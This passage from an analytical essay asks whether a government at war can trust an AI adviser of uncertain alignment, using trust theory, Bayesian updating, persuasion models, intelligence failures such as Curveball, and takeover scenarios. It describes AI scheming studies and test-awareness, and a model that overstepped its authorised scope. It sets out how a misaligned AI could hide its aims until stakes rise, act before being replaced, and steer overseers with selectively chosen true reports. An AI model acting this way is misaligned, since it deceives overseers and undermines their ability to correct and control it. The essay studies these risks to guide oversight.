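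Rosato considers behaviour no better a guide to a state's intentions. Great powers rarely disarm enough to prove that they are peaceful, and at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 they couldn't agree on which weapons were defensive. He also argues that a government that somehow learned a rival's present intentions still wouldn't know its future ones, since new leaders come to power and old ones change their minds. In a 2021 book, he re-examined relationships that supposedly involved mutual trust, including the one between Washington and Moscow at the end of the Cold War, and concluded that the two sides had still mistrusted each other and competed for advantage.

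Kydd and three other scholars answered him in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015). A common reply to this kind of pessimism, which Yoder and Haynes also make, is that uncertainty doesn't justify assuming the worst. A rational government should adjust its estimate when it sees evidence that a benign state would be more likely to produce than a hostile one, even if it never becomes certain.

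This reply seems right about present intentions. Governments routinely act on estimates, and a government that puts the chance of an attack next year at 30 percent should behave very differently from one that puts it at 3 percent. Rosato's point about future intentions is harder to answer, and it applies to AI systems at least as much as to states, because an update can change a system overnight.

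### Four kinds of evidence about an AI

According to Yoder, a state has reason to reassure others only if they could otherwise harm its interests. A misaligned AI that people can still retrain or switch off has the same reason to reassure them, so officials should ask how easily a misaligned system could also have produced each piece of evidence. They can examine the system's behavior in tests and ordinary use, its internal workings, and how its developer trained it.

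In a typical behavioural test, researchers invent a situation in which the system could gain something by breaking a rule, and count how often it breaks the rule. They can repeat this thousands of times and change one detail at a time, which nobody can do with a foreign government. The results show how the system acts in situations that look like the test, but they are much weaker evidence about real situations if the system can tell a test from a real situation.

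Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI to measure how often AI models take "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test (Schoen et al., *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025). Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 set-ups, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions 13 percent of the time. After o3 was trained to reason about rules against such behaviour before acting, the rate fell to 0.4 percent.

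That looks like an enormous improvement, but the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer and that its absence made them more common, so they couldn't rule out that the training had worked partly by making the models more alert to tests. An adviser can reasonably conclude that the new training changed the models' behaviour, but not that it changed their aims.

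Hopman and colleagues got a more reassuring result in a March 2026 paper on how inclined AI agents are to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue their own aims. They built realistic situations in which an agent had something to gain by scheming, and found very little of it. Their checks suggested that this wasn't because the agents recognized they were being tested. They could produce a lot of scheming by adding instructions written to make the agent more independent and more driven by its goal, but the kind of instructions used in real products rarely had this effect. This is probably the best evidence for a government that wants to believe its AI is harmless. But a government at war would be unusually likely to give its AI instructions like the ones that produced scheming, telling it to act independently and put winning above everything else.

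In September 2026 Reuters, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A system can overstep its authority because it has a goal of its own or because it pursues its assigned task too aggressively, so the report doesn't show why the model did so. Either explanation would be a serious problem for a government thinking of giving an AI more access. The case also shows that a developer can find such behaviour and act on it, though the most worrying models are those whose tests would not reveal it.

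Inspecting a system's internal workings could in principle reveal its intentions even if it is good at hiding them. Researchers look for patterns in the network's calculations that correspond to particular ideas, and check whether those patterns appear when they shouldn't. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could use the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not. Access clearly helps, although an objective deliberately trained into a model may be easier to find than one that emerged by accident.

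The training history shows what the developer rewarded, and so which habits the system probably learned. If the rewards favoured finishing a task over staying within limits, officials should expect the AI to overstep. But officials can't tell from a clean history which of the many goals that fit those rewards the system ended up with. Similarly, in diplomacy, the model in *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* shows that reliably rewarding cooperation gives hostile states a strong incentive to cooperate, which makes cooperation less useful as a sign of good intentions. Training is an extreme case of this problem, because the developer rewards good behaviour millions of times before treating it as evidence of good intentions.

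Conduct in ordinary use has the advantage of real stakes, but it is hard to interpret because most of it is routine work that an aligned and a misaligned system would do in the same way. When something goes wrong, as when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, investigators have to work out whether the conduct was a mistake or reflected the system's aims. Someone else may also have interfered, since Rendall and colleagues point to extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate frontier AI systems. The rival would have a strong motive to do this in a war.

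### What a clean record is worth

The official in the running example can use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to work out how much he should learn from good behaviour. Suppose he starts with a 20 percent probability that the AI is misaligned. An aligned system would always pass his tests, and a misaligned one would pass 90 percent of the time because it usually recognises the tests.

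Out of 1,000 such systems, all 800 aligned ones would pass, and so would 180 of the 200 misaligned ones. About 18 percent of the 980 systems with a clean record would therefore be misaligned, so the testing lowers the official's estimate that a system is misaligned only from 20 percent to about 18 percent.

Now suppose the AI does something that a misaligned system would do only 30 percent of the time. For example, it might find a password that would let it copy itself to an outside computer, have good reason to think nobody was watching, and report the password to the security staff. All 800 aligned systems would do this, but only 60 of the misaligned ones would. The probability of misalignment falls to 60 in 860, or about 7 percent. One act that would require a misaligned system to give up a real opportunity is much stronger evidence of alignment than a long list of passes on easy tests,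 for the same reason that Kydd's players learn nothing from cooperation when the stakes are too low.

| What the official sees | Misaligned systems that would do it | Aligned systems that would do it | Probability of misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean test record | 90% | 100% | 18% |
| An act that gives up a real opportunity | 30% | 100% | 7% |
| A serious violation | 10% | 2% | 56% |

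The last row shows how much one violation can raise the estimated probability that a system is misaligned. If one misaligned system in ten would commit a certain violation, and one aligned system in fifty would do so by mistake, a single case raises the estimate from 20 percent to 56. If aligned systems would make the mistake as often as misaligned ones would do it on purpose, the estimate shouldn't change. This is why it matters so much whether a model that exceeds its authority is pursuing a goal or making a mistake.

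More tests may not solve the problem. If each test independently had a 10 percent chance of catching a misaligned system, ten clean results would lower the estimated chance of misalignment to about 8 percent, and fifty would lower it to nearly zero. But the 180 misaligned systems that passed may have done so because they are good at recognising tests. In that case they will also pass the next ten thousand, and the estimate will stay at 18 percent. Real systems are probably somewhere in between, so testers learn more from a new kind of test than from another thousand runs of an old one.

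All of these percentages are invented, and the hardest to estimate is how often a misaligned system would pass. Developers' published risk ratings don't give that figure. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company's report on a model it launched in September 2026, rates the risk from misalignment as "low". Anthropic knows far more about the model than any outsider, but it also sells the model. A risk rating normally reflects what a system can do in its expected use as well as its goals, so a low rating for a commercial product doesn't apply to the same system given free access to a weapons laboratory.

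### Which is easier to judge

The rival state's motives are easier to understand than the AI's, because the state has human leaders and a long history. Its large plans are also hard to hide, since they need many helpers, any of whom might talk, and an army is hard to mobilise in secret. Leaders die or lose office, so a country that is hostile today may not be in ten years, although by Rosato's argument a friendly one may not stay friendly.

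Researchers can study an AI in ways that no foreign ministry can study a rival state. They can put the same AI through the same crisis a thousand times and change one sentence, whereas nobody can rerun July 1914 with a different Kaiser. They can also look inside the AI, though imperfectly, and ask to see everything it has written. If intentions were all that mattered and both parties' circumstances stayed the same, it's not obvious that the AI would be harder to judge than the state.

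A developer may retrain the AI, so the version running the government's networks in autumn may not be the one that passed its tests in spring. The older version's record is still some evidence about the newer one, but officials should give it less weight and test the new version.

The bigger problem is that the AI has never had much power. A rival state has usually had an army for generations, and the government can see how the rival has used it. The government has only observed the AI while people could still correct it, which is an extreme form of Yoder's problem of the rising state. By accepting the help, the government would itself remove some of the limits that may explain the AI's good behaviour. In Kydd's game, a hostile player gives itself away early only if the early stakes are large compared with what comes later. If the government plans to give the AI control of its drones next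 year, the stakes in this year's tests are small by comparison, so by the same logic a hostile AI would not give itself away in them.

Those deciding whether to trust an AI could try to raise the stakes gradually, so that a misaligned AI would find something worth taking at each stage. How well that worked would depend on the AI's patience. A program doesn't age, so it might be able to wait much longer than a seventy-year-old dictator. But a misaligned system that expects its developer to replace it within a few months may never get a better chance, so it has a reason to act early, while people can still stop it.

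## When the AI supplies the intelligence about the rival

A misaligned AI that wanted more access could make the government desperate by reporting that the rival was about to attack. In the running example, the AI may well be the one reading the satellite images and intercepted messages. If it reports that the rival's missiles will be ready by spring, and the generals conclude that only the AI could stop them in time, the case for enlisting the AI depends on the AI's own report.

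### Arguing in a circle

The philosopher William Alston called this sort of reasoning *epistemic circularity*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* defines an argument as epistemically circular if it defends the reliability of a source with premises from that same source. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, gave the example of a person who believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. Anyone who looks out of the window to check is using eyesight to confirm eyesight. A camera wouldn't help, because somebody would have to look at the photographs.

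Alston thought people probably can't avoid such circles when defending their most basic sources of belief, such as perception and memory, and that a circular argument can still justify a belief. (*Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (2016) replies that this view has more serious drawbacks than he realised.) But he accepted that a circular argument can't rationally convince someone who really doubts the source, since that person has no reason to accept the premises.

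A government that suspects its AI is in the doubter's position. Its reasoning would be circular in a slightly wider sense than Alston's, because the conclusion is that the government should enlist the AI, not that the AI is reliable. In the memo, the general still asks officials to drop their precautions against the AI because of something it told them. Alston's narrower kind of circularity can also occur. Suppose the AI reported a convoy last month, and its record lists the report as confirmed. If the confirmation was a photograph that the AI itself had labelled, the record doesn't show that the AI is reliable.

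The government is better off than the person at the kitchen window because it has other ways to learn about the rival. It has diplomats, spies, allies, and analysts who can read intercepted messages themselves, though slowly. It can use these sources to check the AI's claims about the rival if it is willing to spend the time and money.

### Inventions, selections and mistakes

The AI could invent a fact, such as an order to mobilise that nobody gave. It could also mislead with true facts, by reporting the forty trains that carried tanks to the border but not the sixty that carried tanks home. Or it could make an honest mistake, such as taking farm machinery for missile launchers, that nobody could catch because it had searched a million satellite images, too many for any human team to check.

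Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines lying and deception separately and shows that deception doesn't require lying. An official who verifies every sentence in a report will therefore catch an invented order but not trains that the report leaves out. Even if the official is convinced that the AI is loyal, it could still make honest mistakes, such as failing to recognise a tractor.

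### How much an interested adviser can convey

The AI's warning about the rival is what economists call cheap talk, like a state's speech about friendship. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the classic model of how much a listener can learn from such talk. A well-informed sender reports to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The more their preferences differ, the vaguer the report becomes.

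*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky 2024), from MIT course notes, sets out a simple version that can be applied here. Suppose the threat from the rival is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the AI knows it. The government wants its response to match the threat, while the AI wants a response 0.1 higher, because a bigger response gives it more access. Exact figures from the AI are then useless, because the AI would inflate them if the government believed them.

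The AI can credibly convey only which of two bands the number falls in, 0 to 0.3 or 0.3 to 1. The government responds with the middle of the reported band, 0.15 or 0.65. If the threat is exactly 0.3, the AI would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it gains nothing by naming the wrong band. If the AI wanted a response at least 0.25 above the threat, its report would convey nothing.

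The running example may be worse than this, because an AI that wants access might want it whether or not the rival is dangerous. Wolitzky points out that talk conveys no information when the receiver has two possible actions and the sender always prefers the same one. A rational government would ignore such an AI's warnings.

An AI like that could still be truthful about matters on which it has no preference. Wolitzky describes a model by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods, wants to sell one of them, and doesn't care which. The seller can credibly tell the buyer which is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, an AI that wanted to be enlisted for any purpose might give excellent advice on whether it would be more useful in cyber defence or weapons design. Officials shouldn't take its honesty on that question as evidence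 that the threat is real.

### Steering a rational government without lying

An adviser can do much better if it controls the investigation. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The law makes him report everything he finds, but he decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question. Even if the judge knows all this and is perfectly rational, the prosecutor can get far more convictions than there are guilty defendants.

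Their numbers also apply to the running example. The government starts with a 30 percent probability that the rival is preparing to attack, and it will enlist the AI if that probability reaches 50 percent. With no further information, it would refuse. With complete information, it would enlist the AI only when the rival was preparing to attack, which is 30 percent of the time.

Now the AI chooses what to look for. It watches for troop movements, which always precede an attack but also accompany routine exercises. It doesn't check whether the rival has sent blood supplies to the border, which would distinguish an attack from an exercise. In 100 such situations, the results would be as follows.

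| | AI reports troop movements | AI reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Attack coming | 30 | 0 |
| No attack coming | 30 | 40 |

Half of the 60 warnings are correct, so each one raises the probability of attack to 50 percent. The government enlists the AI 60 percent of the time. Every report is true, and the government knows that the AI designed the search to get itself enlisted.

If the government counts a needless enlistment and a missed attack as equally bad, it gains nothing from asking the AI. It makes the right decision in 70 cases out of 100, the 30 real attacks and the 40 quiet periods. It would also have been right 70 times if it had never asked the AI and always refused.

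Asking for stronger evidence helps. If the initial probability is *p* and the government enlists the AI once the probability reaches *t*, the AI can bring about enlistment at most *p*/*t* of the time. When *p* is 30 percent, raising the threshold from 50 to 75 percent lowers this maximum from 60 to 40 percent. But it is better to have someone other than the AI decide where to look, because the government would then find out about the blood supplies.

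Kamenica and Gentzkow's key assumption is that the sender can't distort or hide a result once it is known. A misaligned AI might do both. A perfectly rational government would be in less danger from such an AI than from one that reported faithfully, because it would disregard everything the dishonest AI told it. A rule that forces the AI to disclose all its findings therefore isn't enough, since the AI can steer the government with accurate reports that the government has reason to believe. Real officials aren't perfectly rational, so they also have to worry about an AI that lies.

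### Gehlen and Curveball

Reinhard Gehlen ran German army intelligence on the Soviet Union during the Second World War. In 1945 he surrendered to the Americans and offered them his files and staff. The US Army paid him to rebuild his service, known as the Gehlen Organisation, which questioned prisoners returning from Soviet camps and ran agents in the Soviet zone of Germany. He is a close human counterpart to the AI in the running example, because the Americans had good reason to distrust him and he had a stake in what he reported. They paid him to tell them how dangerous the Soviet Union was, and his value to them depended on that danger.

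The Americans could check very little of what Gehlen told them, because he was reluctant to reveal who his agents were and they had few sources of their own in the places he reported on. In late 1948 the CIA sent an officer, James Critchfield, to examine Gehlen's organisation. He recommended taking it over, and the CIA did so in 1949. Critics have accused Gehlen of exaggerating Soviet strength to keep his funding. The charge is hard to prove or disprove, partly because the Americans had so little to compare his reports with.

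A more certain failure was that the organisation employed a Soviet spy. Heinz Felfe, a former SS officer who joined in 1951, rose to run its counter-espionage against the Soviet Union while working for the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. The KGB helped his career by giving him real information to report. West German police arrested him only in 1961, by which time the organisation had become the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service.

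Forty years later the BND itself passed on information from a source whom the Americans couldn't check. An Iraqi chemical engineer code-named "Curveball" claimed that Saddam Hussein had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The CIA never had access to him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. The BND gave his information to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. A presidential commission later found that the DIA hadn't even tried to validate his reporting, and that analysts had discounted early signs of trouble.

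In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had biological weapons and the means to make them. According to the National Security Archive, both major official investigations found that this claim relied mainly on information the CIA had obtained indirectly from Curveball. *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* quotes a senior BND officer as saying the Germans had always said it was "not proven". Powell said that George Tenet, the CIA's director, had personally assured him that it was "solid". Tenet's deputy, John McLaughlin, later wrote in a statement posted by the Federation of American Scientists that he hadn't known before the speech that the source was a likely fabricator. The warning evidently didn't get from the people who handled the source to the people who used his claims.

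FAS's *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* cites a passage in the commission's report saying that American contractors replicated the alleged design and found that "it works". The test might show that Iraq could have built such a laboratory, but not that it had. An AI could likewise invent a weapons programme whose designs passed every engineering test.

Curveball was exposed after the invasion of Iraq, when a CIA analyst who visited the country in the summer and autumn of 2003 reported serious doubts about him (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Even then, according to the commission, the agency didn't want to admit that he was a fabricator because of how it would look to its own leadership and to "downtown". An official who had persuaded a government to enlist an AI would have the same reason to keep defending the AI's reports.

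### How well people resist a persuasive machine

Curveball needed officials to take his claims to decision-makers, but an AI can make its case to them directly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how persuasive AI systems are in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In most of them, AI models or human persuaders tried to change online participants' opinions on British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

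The AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap. In a separate experiment on donations to Save the Children, an AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence out of a possible pound, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers.

The likely explanation is worrying for anyone who receives intelligence reports. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and persuasion depended more on how many claims a persuader made than on how many of them were accurate. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

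The experiments also point to a partial defence. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to replies of about 55 words and delayed each by about a minute and a half, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. A government could give its AI a page limit and a daily deadline instead of letting it argue with ministers at length, though the AI would still be as persuasive as a champion debater.

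The survey participants had no sources of their own, so intelligence officers should do better. The AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points in a follow-up five to ten months later. But this fading is less reassuring when a cabinet might make a decision in a day and be unable to reverse it.

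In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) studied an adviser that turns hostile after a period of being helpful. They had 25 teams of three students answer trivia questions with an AI assistant and divide points according to whose answers they trusted. For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75 percent of the time. For the next fifteen, the researchers had it try to lower the teams' scores without telling them.

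*Learning to Lie* tested two versions of the hostile assistant. Scores fell with both, but the drop was statistically significant only with the more effective one. The students learned to distrust the AI, but too late to avoid significant harm. Language models that replayed the games in the students' place were also vulnerable. The paper's 2026 conference version likewise concludes that both assistants could harm the human teams.

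Trivia is very different from war planning, but the students' task was easier than a government's in one respect, because they saw the correct answer after every round. A government that enlists an AI to prevent an attack may never learn whether the attack was coming.

### Checking the AI's reports

Officials should first redo the decision without the AI's reports. If the probability of an attack is 60 percent with the reports and 20 percent without them, and the government would enlist the AI at 50 percent or higher, the decision depends entirely on those reports. The warning may still be true, but the government now knows it needs to confirm them. This is harder than it sounds if the human analysts have been reading the AI's summaries for a year, so the government would need a small team that had worked without the AI from the start.

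The next step is to look for evidence that the AI can't tamper with. An ally's satellite images would do if the ally's own analysts read them, and so would a report from a diplomat who drives past the railway yard. Someone other than the AI should choose where to look, and shouldn't tell the AI beforehand.

Officials can also inspect what the AI left out. Suppose it has set aside 10,000 intercepted messages as unimportant, and 2 percent of them contradict its warning. If translators read 200 chosen at random, the chance that none of the 200 contradicts the warning is less than 2 percent. Detecting selective reporting this way takes little work if the government keeps its own copy of the raw messages.

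Then officials can score the AI's past forecasts against outcomes they learned from other sources. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who always gave the 30 percent starting figure in the worked example would score 0.21. The AI that ignored the blood supplies would score 0.15, because the periods it forecast as quiet were always quiet and its 50 percent warnings came true half the time.

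By this measure the AI looks honest and useful, although its reports never improved the government's decisions. The measure can reveal fabrication and frequent errors, but not whether an AI is avoiding the most informative question. Officials should compare the AI's record with what a full investigation would have found, and separately score the reports that would have benefited the AI.

Finally, a second system from the same developer shouldn't count as an independent source. In the worked example, one warning raises the probability of attack from 30 to 50 percent. A second warning of the same quality would raise it to 70 percent if its errors were independent. If both systems learned from the same data and have the same blind spots, or the same hidden aims, the probability stays at 50 percent. It's easy to mistake repetition for confirmation, as with Curveball, whose almost 100 reports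 all rested on his word alone.

A system from another developer is better but may rely on the same intercepts. Some theory supports asking two advisers. Wolitzky shows that a person with two biased advisers can sometimes get the full truth from them by responding to any disagreement in a way that both dislike. But this only stops either adviser from lying alone. Two AI systems could still agree on the same false report if they could coordinate or had learned to make the same choice.

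### Every source wants something

An experienced intelligence officer might find these concerns excessive, because governments already use information from sources with their own interests. Defectors want asylum, allies want weapons, and the air force wants aircraft. Governments compare these sources and keep records of which have been right. By that standard, an AI with three years of accurate reports deserves more trust than most defectors.

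The officer is right that a government shouldn't ignore a source just because the source has an interest in the outcome. In April 1941 Churchill warned Stalin about German troop movements. Stalin suspected the British of trying to drag him into their war. They did have reason to want that, but Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June. A government that discarded every warning from an AI because the AI might benefit could make the same mistake.

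But a record of accurate reports is weaker evidence of an AI's honesty than it seems. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who has to decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. The other party becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and in some situations then benefits from using that credibility to deceive. The KGB built Felfe's credibility in a similar way, by giving him real information to report. Ruining its reputation with a false report would not be worth it to the AI for a slightly larger computing budget, but it would be well worth it for control of the government's weapons laboratories.

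An AI can also build a track record much faster than a human source, because it can answer thousands of routine questions in a week. But those answers are weak evidence of how it would behave when it had a lot to gain.

A warning of an imminent attack is the hardest kind to check because it leaves no time to do so. A misaligned AI could therefore benefit from a false warning, but a true one would be just as urgent. The government can respond without enlisting the AI by dispersing its aircraft, calling up reserves and phoning its allies. These steps would help against a real attack without giving the AI any new access. If the government always responded this way first, the AI would also have less reason to invent an attack.

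## Which defeat could be undone

If the warning holds up and the government can't stop the rival alone, the adviser has to ask what losing would be like and whether the country could recover from it. A simple argument for fearing an AI takeover more than conquest by the rival is that an AI that had taken power might never lose it. Human conquerors grow old and die, the people they rule resist them, and their successors sometimes change course.

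In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls death a natural brake on how long any set of values or power structure can last. Mao Tse-tung's Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people, but within a few years of his death in 1976, his own party was breaking up the collective farms. The party still rules, so a regime can become much less harmful without falling.

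Rulers also need other people to carry out their orders. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides, and Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had ruled for 24 years, fled the capital the same day. Other countries can also drive a conqueror out. Germany held Paris for only four years because Britain and the United States were still fighting. An AI that had taken over the world wouldn't age, might not need human soldiers, and would face no undefeated country.

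### How long conquests have lasted

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, analysed 168 empires from the last five thousand years. They lasted 298 years on average, and half lasted more than 210. The shortest-lived, including the Third Reich, survived a few years, while Elam in ancient Iran and the Pandyan dynasty in southern India each lasted around two thousand. The lifetimes fit a model in which an empire's yearly chance of collapse does not change with age. With an average life of 298 years, that chance is about 0.34 percent.

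*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) found the same pattern in 41 ancient empires, which lasted about 220 years on average. But an article on Resilience describes two larger datasets in which a state's risk of ending rose for its first two centuries and then levelled off. If that is right, a young empire is safer than the constant-chance model implies.

Individual rulers last much less time. In *Here today, gone tomorrow*, Haywood reports a study, done with two colleagues, of Chinese emperors' reigns from 221 BCE to 1911. The reigns also ended at a constant rate. Half were over within ten years, which works out at about 7 percent of the remaining reigns ending each year.

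The adviser needs to know how long conquests last, and neither figure measures exactly that. An empire can lose a conquered people long before it collapses, and a conquest can outlive the emperor who made it. Japan ruled Korea for 35 years, the Soviet Union held the Baltic states for about half a century, and Poland's neighbours denied it independence for 123 years. A list of empires is also less likely to include conquests that failed at once.

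Foreign rule ends partly because people resist it. David Edelstein studied 26 occupations since 1815 in which an outside power held territory without claiming it as its own. According to the Cato Institute's *Occupational Hazards*, he found that a successful occupation needs a long and massive commitment, but that this can provoke nationalist resistance, while discontent in the occupier's own country builds pressure to leave. A rival that meant to annex the country would probably feel less of that pressure than an occupier that had always planned to leave.

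### Fifty years or a thousand

Suppose the rival's rule has a constant 2 percent chance of ending each year, and an AI's rule has a constant 0.1 percent chance. The average duration is 1 divided by the yearly chance, so the rival's rule would last 50 years on average and the AI's would last 1,000. If every year is equally bad under either ruler, the AI's victory would cause 20 times as much harm.

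The 2 percent figure is within the historical range, but the 0.1 percent is a guess because no AI has ever ruled anything. The table shows how the comparison changes with other assumptions about the human ruler.

| Who rules | Yearly chance of ending | Average duration | Chance of still ruling after 100 years | How many times longer the AI would rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical Chinese emperor | 7% | 14 years | 0.1% | 70 |
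| The rival in the example | 2% | 50 years | 13% | 20 |
| An average empire in Ciliberti's data | 0.34% | 298 years | 71% | 3.4 |
| The rival with obedient AI | 0.2% | 500 years | 82% | 2 |
| A misaligned AI | 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 1 |

The ratio also depends on how far ahead the government looks. Over the next hundred years alone, the country could expect about 43 years under the rival or 95 under the AI, so the AI's victory would be only 2.2 times as bad. Most of the twentyfold difference comes from centuries that nobody now alive will see. A cabinet may reasonably care about those centuries, but it should know that the argument depends mostly on them.

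### When the conqueror has obedient machines

The asymmetry shrinks if the rival can use AI to remove the usual causes of its own fall. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill describes how a dominant power could do this by training an AI to understand and enforce a constitution. The power would make its military and police machines obey that constitution and stop anyone from building machines that didn't. It would store copies of the AI in several places and use the original version to check that later ones had kept the same goals. MacAskill also imagines a Stalin who could copy his own mind into every member of the Politburo, the police and the army. Nobody in such a regime would change sides the way the Romanian army did.

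The rival wouldn't need all this at the start. If its leaders could hold power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and use those twenty to secure forty, they would have what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". He and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a regime could make AI supporters permanently loyal much more easily than human ones. In the running example, obedient AI cuts the rival's yearly chance of falling from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. Its rule then lasts 500 years on average, and the AI's victory is only twice as bad as the rival's.

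Others doubt that the machines would stay obedient. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because a regime can't imprison a disloyal program and because automation will leave it with many redundant, angry citizens. This is only partly reassuring, since the regime might lose power to the disloyal programs rather than to its citizens. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* concedes that the idea that societies could stay stable for billions of years is one of the weakest parts of the blog's case for the importance of this century. But the rival wouldn't have to last that long for the asymmetry to shrink.

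Much cruder systems can still help a government hold on to power. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems under different regimes and found that the features that help repression, such as centralised personal data and weak oversight, don't depend on the type of regime and don't necessarily require advanced AI. The rival could therefore become harder to remove long before anyone builds a machine-enforced constitution.

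### What it is worth to decide later

In a 1974 paper on developing natural areas, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a choice is irreversible and waiting will bring useful information, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. This is known as *option value*. For example, people who leave a wilderness alone can still build on it later, when they know more, but they can't get it back after building.

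Suppose permanently refusing the AI's help is worth 0, while accepting it now is worth 10 if the AI is aligned and −30 if it is misaligned. If the chance of misalignment is 20 percent, accepting is worth 2 on average (80 percent of 10, minus 20 percent of 30), so a government that had to decide today should accept.

Suppose the government could wait a year and learn for certain whether the AI was misaligned. The war would have gone worse by then, so an aligned AI's help would be worth only 7. The government would accept 80 percent of the time and refuse otherwise, for an average of 5.6. Accepting today would therefore be worth 3.6 less than waiting, even though it looks better than never accepting.

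That result depends on the year's wait revealing the truth. Suppose it produced only a clean test record, which nine in ten misaligned systems would also produce, as in the earlier example. Waiting would then be worth only 0.2, and the government would do better to accept at once. Option value is a good reason to delay if the tests are good and the front is holding. Weak tests make it a poor reason, and it disappears if the rival would take the capital before the results arrive.

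Defeat by the rival also removes choices, including the choice to enlist the AI. But a defeated people can still organise, emigrate, appeal to other countries or wait for the ruler to die. After a complete AI takeover, people might have no choices left.

### Whether an AI would be the worse ruler

So far the example has assumed that a year under the AI is as bad as a year under the rival. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson of Forethought compares an AI seizing the world with a person or small group using AI to seize it. Contrary to the usual ranking, he leans towards thinking that the AI would be less bad.

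Davidson first compares the average AI with the average human. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and ordinary life does too. Developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour, and can watch them far more closely than any society watches its members. Today's systems are already kinder, more patient and more honest than most people, so he expects future ones to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

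But a random AI or human wouldn't seize power, so Davidson says we should compare the kind of AI that would take over with the kind of human who would. This makes the AI look considerably worse, because a takeover would mean its developers had failed to align it. People also know much less about what a future AI might value than about what humans value, so the worst possibilities for an AI's values are further from the average.

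Davidson thinks this counts against the AI less than it seems to. Whether an AI seizes power depends mainly on whether it respects law, property and human control, and only partly on its long-term goals. Training that fails to make an AI obedient might still make it care about human welfare. He also doubts that an AI would want something completely alien, because he thinks humans and AI systems learn much the same concepts.

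The human also looks worse in this comparison. People who seize absolute power are more likely than average to be narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. They may want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which Davidson considers less likely in an AI. He admits that a dictator with no remaining enemies might behave better, because they would have less to gain from mistreating people. He also gives a lot of weight to competence. An AI able to take over would probably avoid terrible blunders, though a human ruler could too by taking an AI's advice.

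Davidson himself raises the most serious objection to his view. Companies increasingly train AI systems on automated tasks, which reward them for finishing the job rather than for being kind. A system trained this way might fill the future with efficient activity that is worth almost nothing to humans. One reader of the essay added that AI systems learn from human data full of bias and bad behaviour, and that people who hand over control may never get it back.

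Davidson's first step also relies on the good behaviour of AI systems that people can still correct, and a misaligned AI would have reason to imitate that behaviour. He asks who would make better use of the whole future, but a government also has to ask whether its own citizens would survive, because an AI could build an admirable civilisation without them.

Still, he is right that the adviser can't assume a human ruler would be kinder. If a year under the rival were four times as bad as a year under the AI, the AI's victory would be 5 times as bad overall as the rival's, instead of 20 times. If the rival had also entrenched itself with obedient AI, the AI's victory would be half as bad as the rival's, instead of twice as bad.

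### How bad a future led by Beijing would be

The real-world version of this argument is usually about China. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both say a more democratic world depends on democracies being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work. An essay on the investment firm a16z's website goes further, calling Chinese dominance in AI the technology's "single greatest risk".

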